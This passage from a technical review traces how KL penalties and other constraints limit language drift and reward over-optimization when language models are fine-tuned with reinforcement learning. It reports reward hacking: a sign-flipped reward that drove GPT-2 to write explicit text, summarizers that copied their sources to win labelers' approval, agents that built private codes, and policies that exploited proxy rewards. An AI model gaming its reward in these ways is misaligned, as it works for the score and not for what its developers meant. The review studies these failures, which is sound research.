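These samples are weaker evidence about the reward. The classifier was trained on reviews that people wrote, so it was not trained to give random adverbs low scores. A reward that gave broken text low scores might have been enough without the penalty, as the mixture of SPICE and CIDEr was for captions. Ziegler and colleagues did not publish samples from a policy trained with a reward model built from human choices but without the penalty.

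Ziegler and colleagues also do not state which size of GPT-2 wrote the gibberish in the failed runs. The learning curves for the classifier experiments come from a model with 124 million parameters, while the main experiments used one with 774 million. If the smaller model wrote it, the larger one might have taken longer to degenerate, although even the smaller one, trained on web text, was far more capable than the GRU in Facebook's negotiation game.

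In other runs, the further Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move from the reference model, the higher its reward and the less natural its text. They also estimated the highest possible reward at each distance by reweighting many samples from the reference model by exp(r/β). After 2 million continuations, the penalized policies were still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

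### The sign-flip bug

Ziegler and colleagues accidentally tested what the KL penalty preserves when they reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code. Training then favored the text labelers liked least. They noted that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language.

This is puzzling at first, because reversing both terms once gives −r + β ln(π/ρ), which would reward the policy for leaving the reference model. Presumably one reversal applied to the whole expression and the other to the penalty alone, so the penalty's sign changed twice and the policy maximized

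−r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The labelers were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

In the formula for the optimum, the bug changes exp(r/β) to exp(−r/β) and leaves the reference model ρ unchanged. Fluency comes from the reference model, and the reward determines which fluent texts the policy favors. GPT-2 had learned from the web and could write explicit passages in good English, so the penalty did little to discourage them. A policy 10 nats from GPT-2 could write them every time even if GPT-2 did so only once in 22,000 attempts.

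This evidence is an anecdote, with no published samples or scores. Still, it shows that readable output is weak evidence that the reward is working, because a developer who checked only for broken sentences would have found nothing wrong with this model.

### Summaries that copied their source

Summarization failed less dramatically, with a reward that had the correct sign. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used 60,000 human choices for each dataset and fixed β at 0.1 for the news articles and 0.03 for the posts. The policies learned to copy whole sentences. The table shows the copying rates implied by OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) and the results of the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset for factual accuracy.

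| Model | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, and the labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. They preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% of the time on the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries on both datasets. The researchers disagreed with these judgments and suspected that labelers had taken a shortcut, since checking whether a summary copies its source is much quicker than checking its facts.

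The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, because GPT-2 already copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries. If a summary has three sentences and each is copied independently, GPT-2 writes a fully copied summary about once in 1,750 attempts. A policy that always does so then has a KL divergence of roughly 7.5 nats from GPT-2. At β = 0.1, it loses 0.75 points of reward, which is less than one standard deviation of the scores for GPT-2's own summaries.

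Starting from a supervised model sharply reduced the copying, presumably in part because the penalty then measured distance from a model that seldom copied. The summaries also became less accurate, because the supervised model paraphrased badly and often mixed up names, and staying close to it preserved those faults.

Hugging Face found the training brittle and had trouble reproducing the copying result, even though the reward rose. The exact copying rates may therefore depend on details of the original setup. The labelers' preference for copied summaries is better supported, because they also showed it when comparing human summaries with the opening sentences of the source, which involved no reinforcement learning.

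### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to summarization, in Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and then to following general instructions, in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The second paper used versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers first trained these models on human-written answers, then trained a reward model on human rankings, and finally used PPO to raise the scores the reward model gave to the models' answers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

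The objective was

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)]

where ρ is the supervised model, y is the policy's answer to a prompt x, and z is text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The settings were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. As in the 2019 code, the penalty applied to each token. By now, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason for it, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

With a β of 0.02, the penalty was weak for small departures from the reference model but large for text that was very unlikely under it. In this reward model, a one-point lead means that a labeler should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. One point offsets 50 nats of KL, or half a nat per token in a 100-token answer. A policy that wrote tokens with a typical reference probability of 1 in 1,000 would be nearly 700 nats away over the same length, and would need about 14 extra points of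 reward to make up for it.

#### The return of the mixed objective

The term with γ makes this a mixed objective, like the one Paulus and colleagues used for summaries. But InstructGPT's supervised term used general text, so it needed no human answers. Ouyang and colleagues also added it for a different purpose, to recover performance on standard tests that the models had lost during reinforcement learning. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension.

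| Model with 175 billion parameters | SQuADv2 (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| Supervised | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| PPO with KL penalty and pretraining loss | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining loss. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to measure distance from the original GPT-3 and raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. The reward fell considerably, but the drops in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP remained. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to its training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It does not directly measure changes on other inputs, whereas the pretraining data cover a wide range of text.

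#### Setting β to zero

The reverse experiment is more relevant to language drift. Ouyang and colleagues kept the pretraining loss, varied β and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The model did worse without the penalty even though it had many of the advantages that might make the penalty unnecessary, including pretraining on far more text, a reward learned from human rankings and a continuing supervised term.

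However, a fluent answer can also get a low rating if it is padded, evasive or wrong, and Ouyang and colleagues did not publish samples from the model with β = 0. The result is good evidence that the penalty improved the answers in this system, but it does not show whether the penalty kept them in coherent English.

The learning-rate search for InstructGPT suggests that its stability depended on the step size and the pretraining data as well as the KL penalty. For the two smaller model sizes, every run without the pretraining loss diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. Adding that loss made the results less sensitive to the learning rate.

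### How the recipe spread

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and other developers adopted much of its training procedure. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a system with both the per-token penalty and a version of the pretraining loss. Its developers had no access to the original pretraining data, so they used a public set of instructions and answers. The extra term was therefore a supervised loss on example answers again, as it had been for summaries.

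*OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents a software framework for this kind of training, describes supervised training, reward modeling and PPO with a per-token KL penalty as the "classic" method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the penalty as a typical part of learning from human feedback.

The popularity of this recipe is weak evidence about the penalty itself, because developers usually adopted all its parts together. Once the combination worked, few had a reason to test whether a model's English would degrade without the penalty. They were quicker to simplify the controller. Lambert reports that most later systems returned to a small fixed β, and TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, eventually deleted its controller code.

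## What different constraints preserve: grammar and meaning, 2019 to 2023

While OpenAI worked on its training method, other researchers compared ways to keep cooperating agents communicating in English. They used games to test grammar and word meaning separately, which an overall rating of a model's answers can't do.

### A translation game that measures drift

Lee and colleagues wanted to measure the kind of drift that Lewis and colleagues had mentioned in a single sentence. In their setup, one agent translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first agent learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The second agent learns by supervised training on the German sentences, so a private code between the two would earn as much reward as English.

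Both agents were GRUs 256 units wide, pretrained on translated TED talks. The game used captions for 30,000 images in all three languages, so the researchers could compare each message with a human English caption. English BLEU measured drift and German BLEU measured success at the task. The first agent had no incentive to stop writing and tended to repeat a word indefinitely, so the researchers limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

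The experiments also tested two additional rewards. One was the log probability of the message under a separate English language model. The other, grounding, came from a network that scored how well the message matched the captioned image. The results with both agents learning are averages of three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
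| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Grounding added | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia language model added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Wikipedia language model and grounding added | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Caption language model added | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Caption language model and grounding added | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, German BLEU rose by 8 points and English BLEU fell by 15. The additional rewards improved both scores, so the agents did not need to abandon English to do well.

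Grounding added between 1.1 and 2.0 points of English BLEU with each of the four language models Lee and colleagues tried. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and the significance test compared sentences from only one run of each kind. Still, the score rose with all four models. Replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on captions made a bigger difference, 3.4 points, than adding grounding did.

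### Grammar without content

Training on the task reward alone made word frequencies flatter than in English. Words like "a" give the second agent little help with the German, so the first agent used them less and repeated other words. It used more distinct tokens overall than the pretrained agent (3,197 against 2,867) but fewer per message (9.2 against 12.0), and 35% of the tokens in its messages were repeats. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, but it changed his jacket to a shirt.

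The language-model reward had the opposite effect. The agent used only 2,438 distinct tokens and relied too much on the most frequent ones, including quotation marks, which are common in many language-modeling datasets but rare in captions. This is the expected result of rewarding log probability with too little weight on entropy. The next table gives the percentage of words in human translations of TED talks that each agent also produced.

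| Training | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 57 | 38 | 17 | 32 |
| Language model added | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21 |
| Language model and grounding added | 74 | 43 | 26 | 33 |

The language model restored determiners such as "the" but barely improved nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives worse. In the example above, the agent trained with this reward wrote a mostly grammatical sentence about an old man in a jacket but left out "black".

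Words also changed meaning. In one model trained on the task reward alone, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the human caption contained "child", and the second agent could translate it correctly as "kind", the German word for child. Lee and colleagues found fewer such swaps with the language-model reward and none when they also used grounding.

A language model that sees only the English cannot detect that "punk" is a mistranslation of "enfant" in a sentence about a punk sitting on a rock. The standard KL penalty can penalize the error because its reference model is the pretrained policy, which also takes the French as input. If that model gives "punk" a probability of one in a million as a translation of "enfant", each use adds up to 13.8 nats to the penalty. A KL penalty can therefore protect word meanings as well as grammar, to the extent that the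 reference model has learned them, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues named three kinds of drift. The caption that repeated "camping" shows structural drift, and the use of "tree" for the ground shows semantic drift. In pragmatic drift, the trained listener takes a message to mean something that a person would not, as with "Mike has a hat".

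Their picture-guessing game used clip-art scenes with about six human captions each. The speaker and the listener both received 1 point if the listener picked the right picture and −1 if not. Most speakers started from a captioning model trained to describe single pictures.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared several ways of improving this model. They fine-tuned it with and without a KL term, trained it on a mixed objective, or froze it and trained a separate network to choose among 20 of its captions. They tried two such selectors. One scored each caption directly for the pair of pictures. The other, the "noisy channel" selector, used an estimate of how likely a listener was to choose the target after reading the caption, together with the caption's probability under the captioning model.

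The table shows results on difficult pairs, where guessing would succeed half the time. The log probability comes from a separate language model and measures structural drift.

| Speaker | Log probability | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reinforcement learning | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Trained from scratch on the reward | not reported | 98% | 50% |
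| Fine-tuned, no KL term | −442.0 | 82% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned, KL term | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Mixed objective, supervised weight 0.1 | −18.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Mixed objective, supervised weight 1 | −10.7 | 90% | 69% |
| Frozen captioner, direct selector | −10.2 | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner, noisy-channel selector | −10.0 | 83% | 86% |

The KL term removed most of the structural drift, but people understood the resulting speaker less well than the captioning model it started from. Training the speaker against a fixed listener that had learned from human captions raised its success with people to 75%, still below the captioning model's 78%.

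The comparison favors the selectors because they saw both pictures, while the fine-tuned speakers saw only the target and could not tailor a caption to the pair. Freezing the captioner works only if some of its samples suit the task, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected this requirement to be a problem with a general model such as GPT-2.

To isolate pragmatic drift, they had a selector choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When only the selector learned, people identified the picture correctly 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When both agents' image-processing networks also learned, the listener's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%. Every caption was still fluent and true, so neither a grammar check nor a comparison with the target picture would have detected the problem.

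### Learning from a briefly trained copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to the translation game with a method that used no human English after pretraining. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy both current agents, the "students", to make "teachers".
2. Train the teachers on the game for 4,000 steps, which improves their German but lets their English begin to drift.
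3. Have the first teacher translate French sentences into English, taking the most probable word each time.
4. Train the first student on these translations for only 200 steps.
5. Let the second student adapt to the first student's English for 300 steps.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. A short imitation phase should therefore pass on much of the teacher's improvement while filtering out some of its strange English. In most cycles, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

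Lu and colleagues compared the method against mixed objectives. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) groups these with other combinations of supervised updates and game play under the term "supervised self-play". The last column shows how often an image-matching network found the right picture among 20 using the English message.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture |
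|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Task loss only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Task loss only, limited message length | 23.4 | 26.9 | 18.9% |
| Mixed objective, supervised weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Mixed objective, supervised weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Mixed objective, supervised weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

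Seeded iterated learning achieved the highest German score with no loss of English BLEU, and a well-chosen mixed objective came close. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles partway through and continued with ordinary training, the English deteriorated quickly, so the method had not made the agents permanently resistant to drift.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment with limited message length, training on the task alone lowered English BLEU by 6 points, compared with 15 in Lee and colleagues' version. The networks were the same size, but Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, while Lee and colleagues started at 0.001. Lu and colleagues also replaced REINFORCE with a less noisy method that passes an approximate gradient back through the English words. Either change could explain the smaller drop.

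The automatic scores missed some faults. For a man climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". When 22 people compared translations without seeing the French, they preferred the pretrained agent's English to the new method's 59% of the time. When they could see the French, they preferred the new method's 60% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both methods clearly beat training on the task alone.

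Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which did worse than no penalty on both languages. They blamed its entropy term because removing it improved the results, though the agents still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. But their reference model was trained only on English captions and did not take the French sentence as input, so the penalty pulled the agent toward captions in general, whatever the source sentence. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the standard penalty, which uses the pretrained translator as its reference.

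#### The mixed objective's late collapse

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, tested how long these remedies last, which the summarization experiments had left open. With the mixed objective, English BLEU repeatedly held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. Raising the supervised weight delayed the collapse, but too high a weight also made the German worse.

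The gradients from the two parts of the loss began to point in opposite directions at about the time of the collapse. The supervised text came from TED talks while the task used image captions, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch had produced the conflicting updates. The link between the conflict and the collapse is a correlation, and they did not establish how the conflict would cause drift.

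Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it gave human translations a lower probability than the mixed objective did. The follow-up combined the two by adding the supervised loss to the teacher's training, while the student still imitated the teacher. The combination avoided the collapse in runs of about 200,000 steps and finished with the highest English BLEU. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning alone did, but a lower one than the mixed objective did.

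### Several tasks for one listener

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) used a different kind of constraint, making one listener work with several speakers. It first considered a game like the earlier one with the hat and the ball, in which the speaker swaps the two words with probability p and the listener swaps their meanings with probability q. The paper proved that if both agents learn and p + q starts above 1, the two end up with the swapped code.

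This can happen even if the listener starts out mostly correct. Suppose the speaker's probability of swapping, p, is 0.7 and the listener's, q, is 0.4. Because p is 0.2 above an even chance and q is only 0.1 below it, the speaker pushes the listener toward swapping twice as hard as the listener pushes the speaker away from it.

Now suppose a speaker sees a red or green light, and red calls for the hat in one game and the ball in another. Each game has its own speaker, but both speakers start with the same habits and share a listener. If both tend to say "ball" on red, the first speaker pushes the listener toward swapping the words' meanings, and the second pushes equally hard toward the ordinary meanings. The pushes cancel, so each speaker adapts to the listener's mostly correct understanding. Jacob and colleagues proved that the listener never drifts in this setup if it starts out right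 more than half the time, but their proof covers only agents with a single adjustable probability each.

They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders and an executor controls the units. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common orders in a human dataset, so grammar could not drift. Both agents first learned from human games and then trained with PPO on wins and losses. In the multitask version, one executor played under three sets of rules, with a separate instructor for each.

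To test whether the executor still understood the orders as people did, Jacob and colleagues paired it with an instructor that had learned only from human games. This pair won 48.4% of games after single-task training and 60.7% after multitask training. But the multitask executor had played three times as many games in total, because it played as many under each of three sets of rules as the single-task executor played under one. With three times as much training, the single-task executor won 59.2%. For the same total number of games, the multitask advantage was larger with three other instructors, at 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

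They also recorded what the executor built when an order named a particular unit. The probabilities of building a different unit, summed across all unit types, came to 2.98 after single-task training and 1.98 after multitask training. Multitask training therefore reduced semantic drift by about a third. "Swordman" was one of the words with a less stable meaning, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger and an executor that built one by mistake often did better.

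### Elastic Reset

Lu and colleagues had also tried returning the students to the original pretrained model at regular intervals, but the German score soon stopped improving. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, uses a gentler reset. During training, the program keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters:

new average = a · old average + (1 − a) · policy

At each reset, the policy takes the values of this average, and the average then returns to the original model. The second step keeps the policy from moving away indefinitely. As a simplified example, suppose that training moves the policy one unit per step in a fixed direction, a is 0.99 and a reset occurs every 100 steps:

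| Reset | Distance before reset | Distance after reset |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 37 |
| Second | 137 | 61 |
| After many resets | 202 | 102 |

If the average did not return to the original model, the policy would end up 37 units farther from it after every reset, without limit. The full method limits the distance without adding a penalty to the reward, though a developer could use both.

"Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset" reports that the policy recovered quickly after each reset and reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method achieved the best results to date on a small version of the translation game. It also outperformed the baselines, including KL-penalized training, when the reward was the sentiment of film reviews, and it improved a technical chatbot based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The results suggest that there are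 practical ways to use a pretrained model as an anchor without a KL penalty, and that they sometimes work better.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) combines the two ideas by computing the KL penalty against a moving average of the policy. Like Rawlik and colleagues' moving anchor, this penalty mainly limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it can eventually go.

### Failures that a KL penalty leaves open

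Three methods kept most of the grammar in small networks without a KL penalty: selecting from a frozen captioner's samples, seeded iterated learning, and the mixed objective. However, the mixed objective eventually failed in long runs.

Pragmatic drift is harder for a KL penalty to prevent. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write any of six true captions for a picture. A policy that always writes "Mike has a hat" has a KL divergence of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. If this private convention raises the listener's success from 50% to 100%, and so the expected reward by 1 point, the penalty outweighs the gain only when β exceeds 0.56. But a policy that always writes the one caption that would help a person tell the pictures apart has the same divergence, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the private convention would also prevent the useful choice.

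A penalty on the speaker's text also does not prevent changes in the listener. In MiniRTS, the orders were sentences that people had written, but the executor drifted in how it carried them out. Preventing this requires constraining the listener, for example by freezing it or training it with several speakers.

Meaning can also drift in the written reasoning of recent models. Sullivan and Koller describe a model trained on verifiable rewards in which both the style of the reasoning and what its terms referred to had changed. Such a model reads its own reasoning while producing an answer, so the same network is both speaker and listener, and training changes both together.

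## Rival explanations tested, 2020 to 2024

Experiments larger than the translation and picture games came closer to separating the effect of the KL penalty from the effects of three other changes in the same years: stronger pretrained models, rewards that were harder to exploit, and short training runs with small or clipped updates.

Each of these four causes should have a different effect when the other three are missing. If the penalty is responsible, a weak model trained with a penalty and a poor reward should still produce readable text. If pretraining is responsible, a strong model should produce readable text without any penalty. If a better reward is responsible, it should keep even a small network's text readable in a long, unpenalized run, as the mixture of SPICE and CIDEr did for captions. If gentle training is responsible, text should be fine early in an unpenalized run and get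 worse later, and two policies equally far from the reference model should write equally well, whether a penalty or an early stop kept them there.

GPT-2's gibberish without the penalty counts against pretraining as a sufficient cause, but leaves open which of the other three would have been enough.

### What a pretrained translator can still learn

REINFORCE samples from the policy itself, so it mostly tries words that were already likely after pretraining. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this limits what training can change.

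The first experiment simulated the choice of a single token, starting from a real translation model's probabilities for a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for all others. The learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value in translation. After 100,000 steps, the correct token had become the most probable only when it had started in second place. When it had started below fourth, its probability had hardly risen even after a million steps, which the researchers estimated to be roughly the length of a real training run.

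They then trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation a reward of 1, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

A constant reward can change a policy because each update still favors whichever token the policy drew. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, gives the first a probability of 0.60, and is updated with a step size of 1. If it draws the first token, that token's probability rises to 0.77. If it draws the second, that token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.69. Either way, the drawn token ends up above 0.60, so the distribution becomes more peaked even though the reward contained no information. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect. It can raise BLEU because the most likely word is often the right one. Their model's first choice matched the reference in about two thirds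 of cases.

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing preferences, a model that starts with good English should keep it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the model in the earlier experiment had little left to learn from the reward because it had already learned from the same data. They used rewards from one dataset to train two German-to-English models, one pretrained on that dataset and the other on a different one.

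| Training | BLEU, pretrained on the same dataset | BLEU, pretrained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The reward made little difference on familiar data but a large one on unfamiliar data. The constant reward sharpened the second model's distribution more than any other method but did not improve its translations. Adding a baseline helped because BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline even bad samples get some reinforcement. Minimum risk training, a related method that compares several translations of the same sentence, has a similar effect. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that training could raise reference words from the lowest ranks, especially with more random sampling.

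The reply weakens the argument that pretraining acts as a barrier. If a reward can raise the right word from a low rank, a faulty reward can raise a wrong word in the same way. Neither paper describes a KL penalty, and BLEU scores stayed good without one. But BLEU was both the reward and the test, so the test would not have detected errors that BLEU rewards. Choshen and colleagues stopped training when BLEU on their development data had not improved for ten rounds of 5,000 sentences, which kept their run short compared with Ziegler and colleagues' training of GPT-2.

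### Human preference as the penalty weakens

In one experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a series of summarizers with different values of β, the KL penalty coefficient. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

As the policy moved away from the supervised model, labelers at first liked its summaries more. As it moved further, they liked them less, though the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were the opposite of the labelers' choices. One policy was 250 nats from the supervised model. Since summaries were limited to 48 tokens, the average was at least 5.2 nats per token. The policy therefore typically chose tokens to which the supervised model gave a probability below 1 in 180.

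This is strong evidence that distance from the reference model matters, because only β changed between the runs. It also shows that even a reward learned from human choices is unsafe to optimize without limit. It does not show that a penalty works better than a shorter run. The labelers judged overall quality, which can fall for reasons other than broken grammar.

In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the reward models using best-of-n sampling, in which they sampled n summaries from a model without training it further and kept the one that scored highest. As n grew, human ratings of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than ratings of those chosen by the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs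 from the models trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the latter pairs.

The reward models also detected errors that an overlap metric can easily miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. Its main known weakness was a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

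Between 2017 and 2020, the reward became less prone to the kind of fault that had produced fragments. However, the best-of-n comparison cannot show how training on ROUGE would have affected this model's grammar, because every summary in it came from a model that had not been trained on ROUGE.

### Penalty or early stop

Tracking quality through many long training runs would take very many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters on a proxy's scores and recorded how the gold model rated the policy's answers.

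In nearly all of these PPO runs they set β to zero, and the gold score still rose for a while before it fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, d is 7.4 at the peak, which corresponds to 55 nats. If b is a quarter smaller, the ratio is 4 and the peak moves out to 403 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so a moderately better reward may let a policy travel much further before its answers get worse.

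Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues also used the formula to calculate that collecting fresh labels in k rounds during training should raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k. This gain grows with the distance d, which fits the negligible effect of new labels on Ziegler and colleagues' penalized policies.

#### Equal distance, equal quality

Gao and colleagues next added KL penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It made the run settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, an effect they compared to early stopping. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

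This agrees with the idealized calculation for a moving anchor, in which the policy after n unpenalized rounds is exactly the optimum for some fixed β. It also suggests another explanation for InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0. The unpenalized model may have moved too far from its starting point by the end of training, and an earlier checkpoint might have been as good as the penalized model.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. PPO's limit on each round of updates slows this growth. Gao and colleagues noted that the limit seemed to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward. Stiennon and colleagues kept this network's parameters separate from the policy's, because updates to the second network could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy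 early in training.

#### What the curves leave out

With the same small proxy, increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy moved less far in the same number of steps. A stronger pretrained model may therefore have helped by slowing the policy down, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

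Equal KL divergence from the original model indicates equal quality only when the models being compared were optimized by the same method. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning reached a similar improvement only at a much higher KL. KL measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, and much of that change may be unrelated to the reward.

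The gold score also measures language only indirectly. Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself a network and might share a proxy's tendency to reward some kinds of broken text. The only concrete fault they mention, from other experiments with InstructGPT, is that trained policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Length was also the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models held closer to the reference model relied more on length. A tight KL limit can thus leave a policy able to learn only the simplest feature that raises the score.

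### Matching a distribution instead of maximizing a reward

Another way to isolate the cause is to keep the sampling and gradients of reinforcement learning and change only the goal. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) compared REINFORCE with distributional policy gradients. They warned that plain REINFORCE, when rewarded for avoiding toxic text, can end up producing only one string, which is nontoxic but nonsensical.

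The alternative begins by defining a target distribution p over texts. The developer supplies an unnormalized version of it, P(x) = Z·p(x), where Z is a constant. For each text x that the policy π writes, the update uses the multiplier

P(x)/π(x) − Z

in place of the reward minus its baseline. If the target probability of a text is 2% and the policy writes it 1% of the time, the multiplier is Z, so the text becomes more probable. If the policy writes it 4% of the time, the multiplier is −Z/2, and the text becomes less probable. At exactly 2%, the multiplier is zero. In REINFORCE, a text that beats the baseline goes on gaining probability however common it already is.

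The KL penalty works similarly. It adds −β ln(π/ρ) to the reward, where π is the policy and ρ is the reference model, and so lowers the reward for text that the policy writes more often than the reference model does. Because this term depends on the policy, differentiating it adds a term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues showed that the added term averages to zero, so an ordinary policy-gradient update is correct.

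Policy-gradient updates therefore do not force a model onto one string, as long as something in the multiplier counteracts overuse. The target can also describe a whole collection of texts, for example by requiring that half of them mention women. A reward that scores each text separately cannot express such a requirement. As with the KL penalty, the good English in the target usually comes from the pretrained model.

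### When a small KL buys a large reward

Even a strong KL penalty does not protect against some reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can gain a great deal of reward with very little KL divergence from the reference model and no improvement in quality.

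Suppose the reference model writes some kind of worthless text once in a trillion attempts, and a policy writes it once in a thousand but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

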